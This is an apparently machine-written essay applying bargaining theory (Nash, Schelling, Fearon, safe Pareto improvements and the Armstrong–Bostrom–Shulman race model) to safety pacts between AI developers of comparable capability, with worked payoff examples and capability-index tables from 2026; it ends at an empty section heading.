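# Bargaining over AI safety commitments when several developers have comparable capabilities

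## AI developers at comparable capability, and what they bargain over

Companies that train the most capable AI systems publicly promise to test models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft, and hold them back if the tests go badly. Keeping such a promise takes time and money, and a company that keeps it may lose ground to one that does not. A developer far ahead of its competitors can wait without losing its lead. It can also threaten them, or accept payment for holding back. When several developers have about the same capabilities, these moves work differently, because the others can often make the same threats and offers.

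Suppose four developers each have a model nearly finished. Each thinks that its model carries some risk of serious harm and that three more months of testing would reduce the risk. Each is willing to delay, but only if the other three do too. They all want a joint delay, but they disagree about the terms. One wants six months. Another claims to have done its testing already and asks for something in return for waiting. A third announces that it will release at once if anybody else does. None of them can observe the work in the others' laboratories.

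Capability parity means that two or more developers are close enough in capability that none can count on staying ahead. The lead is the capability gap between the first developer and the second, measured in points on a scale or in months of progress.

### What a safety commitment costs

A safety commitment is a promise to test, secure, delay or withhold an AI system under given conditions. Each of the four developers has made a conditional commitment, which applies only while other named parties do the same or while a specified situation lasts.

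*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) says that responsible development requires a company to test its systems for safety and security, assess their social effects before release, and be willing to delay a release or abandon a project that cannot meet the required standard. Testing takes staff, computing time and sometimes new research. Security mainly means protecting the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. The access controls that slow a thief also slow the company's own researchers.

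If being first is valuable, a developer loses by delaying. Early customers may find it hard to switch, and the first company can secure scarce hardware, data and talent before the rest. Askell and colleagues note, however, that late entrants can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its dealings with the market and the regulator, and that some studies find they often do better than the pioneer. If that held for AI, the pressure to cut corners on safety would be weaker.

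A company gives up more by slowing its training than by delaying a release for the same length of time. If it holds back a finished model for three months, it loses sales but can still use the model internally and train the next one. If it slows training, it loses capability as well as sales.

Companies give up less by withholding a system from only part of the market, and some do this. In November 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In testing, the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

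### Threats and side payments

A coercive threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless it does, or stops doing, something. Any developer can threaten to go back to developing as fast as possible unless a rival accepts a delay, since this requires no special assets, but doing so would expose both to the same risk of an accident. A developer that sells access to its models can threaten to cut off a rival whose products run on them. This threat is weaker when capabilities are comparable, because the rival can buy a similar model elsewhere. Refusing to rent out computing power may hurt a rival more, because two companies with equally good models can own very different amounts of hardware. A developer can also threaten to lobby for rules that fall mainly on a competitor, such as a ban on publishing model weights, which would not restrict a company that never publishes them.

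A threat to resume the race is hard to distinguish from an ordinary conditional commitment, because "We will wait while you wait" implies that the company will stop waiting if its rival does. A company that returns to its old pace after a rival stops waiting may only be protecting itself. It makes a threat when it announces the return beforehand to influence the rival, but the rival will often be unable to tell whether a statement is a threat or an ordinary commitment.

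A side payment is money, computing power, access, market share or another concession that one party gives in return for agreement. Sharing safety methods requires the smallest sacrifice, since the giver keeps the methods and the recipient can then meet its commitment more easily. The giver still loses some competitive advantage, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. A developer with spare computing power could lend some for testing. Developers could also pool part of their profits during a delay, so that the one with the most to lose from waiting does not bear the whole loss. However, competitors paying each other to delay products looks much like a cartel. Askell and colleagues answer part of this worry by pointing out that companies can agree on a level of investment in safety and still compete in everything else.

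In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as able as people across most work) before OpenAI did. This amounts to a very large side payment, promised in advance. It depends on everybody being able to recognise which project is ahead.

### How close the leading developers are

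The research institute Epoch AI publishes the most convenient measure of model capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, which makes it possible to compare models too far apart in capability for any one benchmark to compare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

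OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023, and no model has come near that since. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, which held the top place for a median of about seven weeks. Many of them displaced another model from the same company, though The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as having changed hands 17 times. Based on the developers named in a later Epoch AI table, the top place passed from one company to another nine times in that period. OpenAI held it continuously from April to November 2025 and again from December 2025 to June 2026. A company's lead has therefore sometimes lasted half a year or more, long enough to use in bargaining.

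The same table gives scores as of 1 September 2026. The best models have improved by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 14-point gap between models corresponds to about 12 months of progress.

| Developer | Best-scoring model | Score (90% interval) | Months behind the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 0.7 |
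| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 5.4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 6.3 |

These figures were out of date within weeks. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 169 each, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 166. A single release had cut Google's lag from more than four months to less than three. At 14 points a year, a company that paused training alone for three months could expect to lose 3.5 points relative to its competitors, more than the 3-point gap between the leaders and Google.

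The pattern continued in November on a different scale, the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65. Late in the month, the AI commentator thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 led only at its maximum setting. One setting lower, the top models tied at 62.

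Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were at parity on public scores in late 2026, and others were close behind. Moonshot, a Chinese company that has published the weights of earlier Kimi models, was a little over four months behind in September. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight model matches the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. If the three leaders all stopped advancing for half a year, at least one other developer would probably catch up.

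### Why parity is hard to establish

Outsiders can score only the models they can test. In late April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored nearly six points above Claude Opus 4.7 on the general index, a lead of about five months. Anthropic also had Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of which appears in Epoch AI's data without a general score. On the cybersecurity version of the index, Mythos Preview scores 165 and GPT-5.5 scores 162. Less than seven weeks after late April, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and took first place on the general index. A negotiator who relied on the April scores would have credited OpenAI with a lead that was nearly gone.

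The scores are also imprecise. The 90% intervals of the top models in September were about six points wide, equivalent to five months of progress, yet Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change at the top. It also refits the whole scale as it adds benchmarks and models. In 2026 it adopted a new statistical method, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents as a way to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty. From September to October, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 and Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 164 to 166, so the gap between them changed less than either score.

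Which developer leads also depends on the field. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a record score of 170 for Astra in mathematics, but 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Fable 5.1. If models that write code well speed up the development of later models, the software engineering scores may better predict who will lead in a year. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the same two models equally on its Intelligence Index in September, but Astra did the work at about 40% of the cost.

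Even less is public about the inputs. Epoch AI's data include no figure for the computing power behind most recent closed models, and the entry for GPT-5 is labelled "speculative". No public index tracks how fast a laboratory's internal research is moving. Developers therefore have room to bluff. A developer that wants payment for waiting has reason to exaggerate how close its next model is, and one that wants an exemption from a pause has reason to understate it.

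### The problem as Askell and colleagues saw it in 2019

The 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues predates these models and draws its examples from self-driving cars and facial recognition, but its account of the incentives is still a useful starting point. It describes a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its expected position in the race improves and the others' positions worsen, so they cut theirs too. They all end up roughly where they began, but with riskier systems. In the extreme, companies cut so much that winning is barely worth it. Drug makers also gain from reaching the market early, but according to the paper, they do not race to the bottom in this way because regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of an unsafe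 product.

The paper puts the choice in a small table of payoffs. Let *a* be what a company gets if it and its rival both show restraint, *b* if it shows restraint alone, *c* if it alone races, and *d* if both race. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the rival's restraint. Restraint is then the better choice if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more (a higher *p*), gain more from cooperating together (a higher *a*), lose less from being the only one to hold back (a higher *b*), gain less from exploiting the other (a lower *c*), and do worse when everyone races (a lower *d*).

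The paper argues that close competition worsens the problem mainly by raising *c*, the payoff from racing alone, because a small saving on safety can decide which of two nearly level companies comes first. In an invented example, *a* = 8, *b* = 0 and *d* = 3. If *c* is 6, a company should show restraint once it is more than 60% sure that its rival will too. If *c* is 7, the threshold rises to 75%, and if *c* is 8 or more, even certainty about the rival is not enough. With four developers, assume that one defector spoils the restraint of the rest and that their choices are independent. A company that is 90% confident in each of the other three then has only a 73% chance that all of them hold (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), just short of the 75% needed when *c* is 7.

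Askell and colleagues think that a one-shot game like this tends to be too pessimistic, because companies interact repeatedly and can reward or punish each other later. They add that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a one-shot game. They also concede that companies can cooperate to varying degrees, and that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement.

The paper barely discusses threats and mentions payments only in a footnote, which says that cooperation is more likely if the parties can redistribute the gains. Suppose developer A gets 8 from mutual restraint and developer B only 2, while each would get 3 from racing. Without a payment, B will refuse restraint because it gets more from racing, even though restraint yields a higher total (10 rather than 6). If A pays B more than 1 and less than 5, both do better than they would by racing. The exact amount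 depends on how they bargain, and A could lower it by credibly threatening to make the race worse for B.

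## How threats and payments work between equals

How much A should pay B in that example depends on what each would get without an agreement, its disagreement payoff. The mathematician John Nash built his theory of bargaining on this quantity. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, gives each party its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever the agreement adds. If the parties can pay each other money, party 1 receives

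(*S* + *d*₁ − *d*₂) / 2,

where *S* is the total value of the agreement and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two disagreement payoffs. Party 2 receives the rest. A and B have equal disagreement payoffs, so they split the total of 10 evenly, which means that A pays B 3.

### What a threat is worth

Only the difference between the disagreement payoffs affects the split, so a party can improve its share by making failure worse for the other side. Nash allows for this. Before they bargain, each party announces what it will do if the talks fail, and the two announcements together determine *d*₁ and *d*₂. Carrying out a threat would lower the target's disagreement payoff by the harm done and the maker's by the cost of doing it. The maker therefore gains half the difference:

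(harm to the target − cost to the maker) / 2.

A threat that would harm the target by 20 and its maker by 5 is worth 7.5, half the difference. A threat that would harm both equally is worth nothing. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) gives an example in which two players get 3 each, but one of them can cut its own payoff to 0 and the other's to 1. The threat would harm its maker by 3 and the target by 2, so the solution leaves both at 3.

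If two developers can each harm the other by 20 but lose 5 by doing so, both disagreement payoffs fall by 25. The split stays the same, so neither gains anything, but both would now be worse off if the talks broke down.

Developers with equal capabilities can still have unequal threats. In another of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, two players can share a total of three points, and each can guarantee itself zero. But player 1 has a move that always leaves it one point ahead of player 2, even when both lose points, so the solution gives player 1 two points and player 2 one. Two AI companies with equally good models could be in this position if one rented its data centres from the other.

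Nash's theory assumes that agreements are enforceable, and his earlier paper *The Bargaining Problem* assumes that the parties are equally skilled at bargaining and fully know each other's preferences. Laboratories that hide their progress from each other do not meet the last condition. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) call solutions of this kind an advance assessment of the players' positions, which is a more modest claim than a forecast of what they will agree to.

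### Two developers, with and without a lead

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Two developers compete for a prize of 100, which goes to whichever first builds a very powerful system. If they race, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If they make a pact to slow down and test, the chance falls to 5%. (The example fixes these risks in advance, whereas in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman the teams choose how careful to be.)

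| Situation | Developer 1 | Developer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Race, winning odds 80/20 | 64 | 16 |
| Pact that makes the odds equal | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Pact that keeps the odds at 80/20 | 76 | 19 |
| Race at parity | 40 | 40 |
| Pact at parity | 47.5 | 47.5 |

With odds of 80/20, a pact that makes the odds equal lowers the leader's payoff by 16.5, so the follower must pay the leader at least that much to agree. The follower would pay up to 31.5, because the pact raises its payoff from 16 to 47.5 before any payment. Nash's formula sets the payment at 24, which leaves the leader with 71.5 and the follower with 23.5.

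Both developers do better under a pact that keeps the odds at 80/20 than they do by racing, even if neither pays the other. Under Nash's formula, the leader would pay the follower 4.5, because the pact adds 15 to the total, the formula splits that gain equally, and the leader would otherwise get 12 of it. A follower asked to pay for a pause should therefore first find out whether the pause will let it catch up.

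When two developers are equally likely to win, both prefer the pact to racing, so neither has to pay the other to join. This also holds when the odds are slightly uneven. Racing is worth 80 times a developer's chance of winning, which is less than the 47.5 it gets from the pact as long as that chance is below about 59%.

A threat to race recklessly is also worth less at parity. Suppose a developer threatens to abandon all precautions if the talks fail, which would lower the chance of surviving the race from 80% to 60% and leave each side's odds of winning unchanged. If those odds are 80/20, the leader's expected payoff would fall by 16 and the follower's by 4. The threat is worth 6 to the follower under Nash's formula, while the leader would hurt itself by making the same threat because it has more to lose from a catastrophe. At parity, each would lose 10, and neither gains by threatening.

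Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study a similar choice between states. Their treaty on AI development relies on tamper-resistant devices attached to AI chips, which would let each state check what the others' chips are doing. They set the value of mutual compliance at 1 and count losing the race as 0, the same as a catastrophe. Complying is then better than breaking away if

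value of winning × (1 − probability of catastrophe) × probability of winning < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe is 10%, a state should comply unless it has at least a 74% chance of winning. Each of two equal states has a much lower chance than that, as long as the first to cheat cannot build a large lead before the other notices.

The same condition applies to joining the treaty. Aarne and Petrie say that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might join under plausible assumptions, and that if it refuses, the follower could offer it concessions. With the values just given, this leader expects 1.08 from racing and would refuse. It would join if concessions made the treaty worth 8% more to it, or if it put the probability of catastrophe above about 17%. If winning is worth 2, the concessions would have to add 44%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states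 would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed by AI. Counting that difference would make racing more attractive than their formula suggests.

### Four developers and one that stays out

Suppose four equal developers compete for a prize worth 100. If all of them race, each has a one-in-four chance of winning and an 80% chance of surviving to collect, for an expected payoff of 20. If all of them join a pact, each has an expected payoff of 23.75.

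One developer can do much better by staying out while the other three slow down. If this holdout has half the odds of winning and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 85%, it gets 42.5 and the other three get 14.2 each. They could pay it to join, but it would want at least 42.5 of the 95 that a full pact is worth. That would leave 17.5 for each of the others, less than they would get by racing.

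A clause that voids the pact unless all four developers join solves this problem. A holdout would then face a four-way race and get 20, so it does better by joining and getting 23.75. The clause is also credible, because if one developer refuses, each of the other three gets 20 by racing and only 14.2 by slowing down without the holdout.

The clause deals with open refusal but does less about secret cheating. A developer that joins and then secretly races gets 42.5 if nobody finds out, and 20 if the others find out at once and race too. It gains by cheating if its chance of going undetected is above one in six.

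Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, explain why holdouts are common even when bargaining works well. Under the Coase theorem, roughly, parties who can bargain freely and without cost will reach an efficient agreement. Dixit and Olson add an earlier step, in which each person decides whether to bargain at all. If the agreement will provide something that benefits everybody, such as lower risk, a person may stay out and leave the others to provide it. If enough people do this, the agreement fails. An all-or-none clause cancels the agreement unless everyone joins. This removes the benefit of staying out, but only if those who join would really abandon the project when someone doesn't. If three of four developers could do well by slowing down on their own, they would be tempted to go ahead, and the fourth could safely ignore the clause.

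The clause also gives every member a veto. Among four equals the vetoes cancel out, but a veto that only one party holds is worth a lot. Kohlberg and Neyman describe four players who get 1 each unless player 1 reduces everybody's payoff to zero. The threat raises player 1's share to 1.5 and lowers the others' to about 0.83 each, because player 1 would lose 1 if it carried out the threat, while the other three together would lose 3. With only two players, the threat would be worth nothing. If player 1 would lose an extra 1 by carrying it out, its share falls to 1.25, and if it would lose an extra 2, the advantage disappears.

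They also calculate that in a very large group, an official whose approval everybody needs can claim 25% of the total output. If the group needs the approval of two officials, the pair can claim 42%, but if either official's approval is enough, the pair can claim only about 8%. By the same arithmetic, a threat to cut off a rival's access to a model loses most of its force once somebody else sells a similar model. Penalties for unjustified refusals also weaken the threat. An official who expects a penalty equal to half the damage from refusing can claim only a quarter as much as one who expects no penalty.

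Some members of a group can also join together against another member. Aarne and Petrie give the example of an agreement in which three states or blocs must keep approving the rules that AI chips follow. Even if approval requires only a simple majority, two of them could block it and make demands of the third. Economists disagree on how to count such threats. Ray and Vohra (2024) propose a solution in which a coalition's threat limits the agreement, rather than being subtracted from the gains as a disagreement payoff is. Roughly, the coalition's members must get at least what they could secure by themselves. In the four-developer example, three developers could together secure 42.5 by slowing down without the fourth, or 60 by racing. A full pact already gives the three 71.25, so neither threat would improve their terms.

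### Making threats and promises believable

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) distinguishes two kinds of threat in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A country that says it will fight if attacked is usually just describing what it would want to do anyway. Schelling is more interested in threats that the threatener would have no reason to carry out, either before or after the other side defies them. The threat to void the four-developer pact is of the first kind. The follower's threat to race recklessly is of the second, because carrying it out would lower the follower's payoff by 4 and bring it no benefit.

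A party can make the second kind believable by binding itself in advance. Schelling's example is a buyer who is willing to pay $20,000 for a house. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. The seller now knows that holding out for more is pointless. One weakness is that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Public statements can also bind a party if it would lose its reputation by backing down.

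If both sides can make binding commitments, the side that makes the first firm offer wins, because the other can only accept or refuse. But if each commits before learning of the other's commitment, they may commit to demands that cannot both be met. Suppose the two equal developers are dividing the value of their pact, which is 95. Each gets 40 from racing, so each could accept as little as 40 or demand as much as 55. If both publicly commit to 55, the demands add up to 110 and they race. Parity makes this more likely when neither side has an obvious reason to give way.

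Schelling also recommends breaking a large threat into small ones. A country may not believe a donor's threat to end all aid, since both would suffer, but small cuts for small offences are easier to carry out and show that more will follow. A developer could likewise withdraw its shared safety research one project at a time. The terms need to be precise, because if they leave room for judgement, both sides may prefer to decide that a breach did not count.

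Promises raise similar problems, because each side must trust the other to follow through. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Neither wants to pay first. If they divide the sum into many small contributions, neither risks more than one contribution at a time. Developers could extend a pause week by week in the same way. They would also have to base the agreement on something they can observe, perhaps the amount of computing power in use, even if their real concern is how carefully the others test.

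Regular dealings also make threats easier to enforce. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in a repeated game with contracts than in Nash's original one-off game.

Schelling notes that competitors who avoid paying each other for fear of looking like a cartel may settle for a smaller joint profit that divides in roughly the agreed proportions without payments. Another way to avoid payments is to link two issues. Suppose two projects each cost 3 and are each worth 2 to A and 4 to B. A would not pay for either alone, so if they handle the projects separately, B must pay for both. If B offers to do one on condition that A does the other, A spends 3 and gets benefits worth 4, while B's costs fall from 6 to 3. Two developers could similarly divide testing for cyberattacks and biological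 weapons without paying each other.

### When the balance is about to shift

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate that strength. The same problem can prevent a pact in the two-developer example. Suppose developer A believes it has an 80% chance of winning the race, while B thinks the chances are even. A will then want at least 64 from a pact and B at least 40, for a total of 104. The pact is worth only 95, so no way of dividing it would satisfy both.

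Fearon's other main answer is the commitment problem, in which the sides fail to agree because one will later have reason to break the deal and cannot bind itself now. Suppose that A and B are equal today and consider pausing for a year, but A has ordered far more chips and will have an 80% chance of winning when the pause ends. B cannot rely on getting 47.5, because A can then threaten to race unless B accepts new terms, and Nash's formula would give B only 23.5. B gets 40 by racing now, so it refuses to pause.

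Both would be better off if A could credibly promise not to reopen the deal. If it cannot, it can pay B at least 16.5 at the start, in cash or computing power that B keeps whatever happens. A still expects up to 55, compared with 40 from racing. A promise to pay at the end of the year would not help, because A could refuse by then.

Powell argues in a 1996 article and in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) that war is least likely when the existing division of benefits matches the distribution of power, so parity alone does not minimize the risk. In his model, a side that would get much more by fighting than it has now will demand a change.

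A pact that worked between a leader and a follower can therefore fail once they are equal. With odds of 80/20, a pact that kept those odds gave the leader 76 and the follower 19, and both preferred it to racing. If the follower catches up and the terms stay the same, the follower still gets 19 from the pact but would now get 40 from racing. The former leader has to give up at least 21 to keep the follower in the pact. It would still be better off doing so, since it could keep as much as 55, compared with 40 from racing.

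### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken

How much threats and payments help depends on which game the developers are playing. Writers on AI mostly choose among three games, which differ in how a player ranks the four possible outcomes.

| Game | From best outcome to worst |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | race alone, restraint by both, race by both, restraint alone |
| Stag hunt | restraint by both, race alone, race by both, restraint alone |
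| Chicken | race alone, restraint by both, restraint alone, race by both |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. In chicken, each prefers to race if the other holds back, but would rather hold back than have both race.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how the first can turn into the second. Two countries with equal prospects each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *k* for the added danger. Let *x* be the chance that a country at the normal pace still comes first when the other accelerates. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

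(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *k*.

If the cost is higher than that, they face what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same two stable outcomes as a stag hunt. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, a country that accelerates alone gains 24 before the cost of the danger. A cost of 10 is too small to deter it from accelerating, but a cost of 30 is enough. If the two countries are so close that a slight acceleration practically guarantees first place, *x* is near zero and the gain is close to 40.

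The paper also considers the case where AGI arrives at an uncertain time and the countries earn returns in each round until then. Suppose each country picks one pace and keeps to it, and the cost is 10. If there is a 10% chance of AGI in each round, mutual restraint is stable only if it earns a country about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it must earn 14 more. This condition is hard to meet, because companies that skip tests and release early will probably earn more in the meantime. Restraint is easier to maintain if both countries threaten to accelerate permanently after the first breach and expect many more rounds, but they must be able to detect a breach.

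*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026 by a philosophy teacher, argues that most people who talk about the race have chosen the wrong game. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument from 2024 that a treaty would be very unstable in a close race, because each side would be tempted to break out and gain a decisive advantage. The post replies that breaking out is worthwhile only if the winner is likely to keep control of its AI. Racing against a rival that has stopped is a bad bet if the probability of disaster is higher than

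*W* / (*W* + *D*),

where *W* is how good it is to win and *D* is how bad a disaster would be, both compared with nobody building the system. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Above it, the race is a stag hunt.

The post is right that the fear of losing does not affect this threshold, but it does affect how much the two sides must trust each other. Suppose winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth −9, and the probability of disaster is 20%. If losing is worth −1, a developer should show restraint when it is more than 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is worth −3, it must be more than 62% sure. The game is a stag hunt in both cases, but a developer that fears losing more needs much better verification. A developer that is well ahead and thinks a disaster unlikely may prefer a race to a joint pause, in which case assurances alone will not persuade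 it to stop.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be, and how much a little extra speed improves the odds of winning. Developers can differ on all of these, so one may see a stag hunt where another sees a prisoner's dilemma. A pact between them would have to satisfy the one that is less worried about disaster.

The four-developer example is a prisoner's dilemma, since the holdout gets more than it would from the pact and the others would rather race than be left behind. It becomes a game of chicken if racing is dangerous enough. Suppose the chance of surviving an unrestrained race is 50%, so each developer gets 12.5 from it. The three that slowed down still get 14.2 each beside a lone holdout, so they would lose by voiding the pact, and their threat to do so under the all-or-none clause is no longer credible. They would instead pay the holdout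 its 42.5, because that leaves them with 17.5 each, which is more than 14.2. A developer can therefore extract more by refusing to join the pact when the race is more dangerous.

### Agreements between parties that expect different outcomes

Negotiation is also difficult in the game of Chicken, because each player may expect the other to give way. In one version, a player who dares while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets 1. They could toss a coin for the two roles and get 3 each on average, but a player confident of getting 5 will refuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, look for agreements that both players can accept without settling whose expectation is right. Such an agreement, called a safe Pareto improvement, leaves no player worse off than in the original game, however they would have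 played it.

| Outcome | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In their example, player 2 also has a third move, to concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede voluntarily, because swerving is always better for it, but the players' agreement can require it to. The players first write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper, and a binding contract then determines what they must do. If player 1 has written "dare" and player 2 "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3 of the 8. If both have written "dare", the contract requires either a real crash or both swerving, chosen at random.

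Every payoff in the new game is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. By contrast, a contract that only made the crash less harmful could backfire. In one equilibrium of the original game, each player dares one time in six and they crash in about 3% of games. If a contract raised the crash payoff to −2 and changed nothing else, each would dare two times in five, they would crash in 16% of games, and their average payoff would fall from 2.7 to 2.2. Under the full agreement, each still dares one time in six, and they get 3.8 on average.

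Developers that cannot agree on who would win a race might still agree to share test results that reveal dangers and to guard their models if their talks fail. This would make the race less harmful. But each might then bargain harder because failure would be less frightening, so they would also have to improve the terms for a developer that gives way.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated random games to see how often such agreements exist, and found that allowing payments between the players makes the agreements considerably more common and more valuable. They assume that people will play two games with the same structure in the same way, but the boards of two companies may not. The players must also be able to make binding joint commitments, and companies that can have already overcome much of the commitment problem.

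AI systems that bargain for their owners might find it easier to make binding commitments. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni imagines two AI agents that can prove to each other which procedure they will follow. One agent's procedure might be to demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise to accept no less than half. Each may refuse to learn about the other's commitments until it has made its own, so that the other gains nothing by committing first. If they commit to incompatible demands, each does what it said it would do without a deal, which may mean conflict. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents will predict each other correctly or reach an equilibrium, so even agents that can commit perfectly may end up in a conflict neither wanted.

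## How a shrinking lead affects safety and shared winnings

The examples so far treated the danger of a race as fixed. In practice, each developer decides how careful to be, and its decision may depend on how far ahead of its rivals it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and several later models build on it.

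### The leader's choice when everyone knows the lead

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, ranging from 0, when teams don't mind who wins, to 1, when they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

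Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety below *s* − Δ. It then wins and gets slightly less than *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

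| Lead (Δ) | Leader's safety, *e* = 1 | Leader's safety, *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an enmity of 0.4, a lead of 0.4 is enough for complete safety. At an exact tie the winner takes no precautions, and disaster is certain.

A lead of 0.1 equals a tenth of the speed a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If that gain were six months, the 0.7-month gap between Anthropic and OpenAI on Epoch AI's September scores would be a lead of about 0.12. At an enmity of 1, the leader would accept an 88% chance of disaster. That figure is too extreme to take as a forecast, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins.

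The follower could push the leader's safety down further by committing itself to no precautions at all. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader would have to cut its safety from 0.25 to 0.1 to stay in front. The leader's payoff would fall by 0.15 and the follower's by 0.09, so under Nash's formula the threat is worth 0.03 to the follower. As before, the threat is credible only if the follower can bind itself. When the two are tied, the threat is worth nothing because safety is already zero.

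### What changes if the teams do not choose at the same time

The collapse at a tie depends on the model's assumptions that the teams choose once, simultaneously, and cannot make binding commitments beforehand or punish anyone afterwards.

If two equally capable teams have an enmity of 0.4 and one publicly commits to complete safety before the other chooses, the second can win by being slightly less careful. The second team then gets almost 1 and the first gets 0.6 from its rival's success, whereas both would have got 0 by choosing at the same time. Each team would rather go second, so both may wait for the other to commit, as in the game of chicken. If the enmity is 1, a team gets nothing from its rival's success and so has no reason to commit.

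When there is a lead, the follower's commitment helps even more. If the follower commits to complete safety, the leader can also be completely safe and still win. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's payoff rises from 0.25 to 1 and the follower's from 0.15 to 0.6. The leader would therefore have good reason to offer something in return for this commitment. The leader gets no comparable benefit from committing first, because the follower would overtake it if it chose any safety level above 0.25.

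If the teams can revise their choices but can't commit to them, Armstrong and colleagues expect each team to keep cutting its precautions slightly in response to the other's last cut. Continued interaction can also support restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. When the firms are tied, both pause if their capabilities are only a little above the safe level and race if they are further above it.

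### Sharing the winnings

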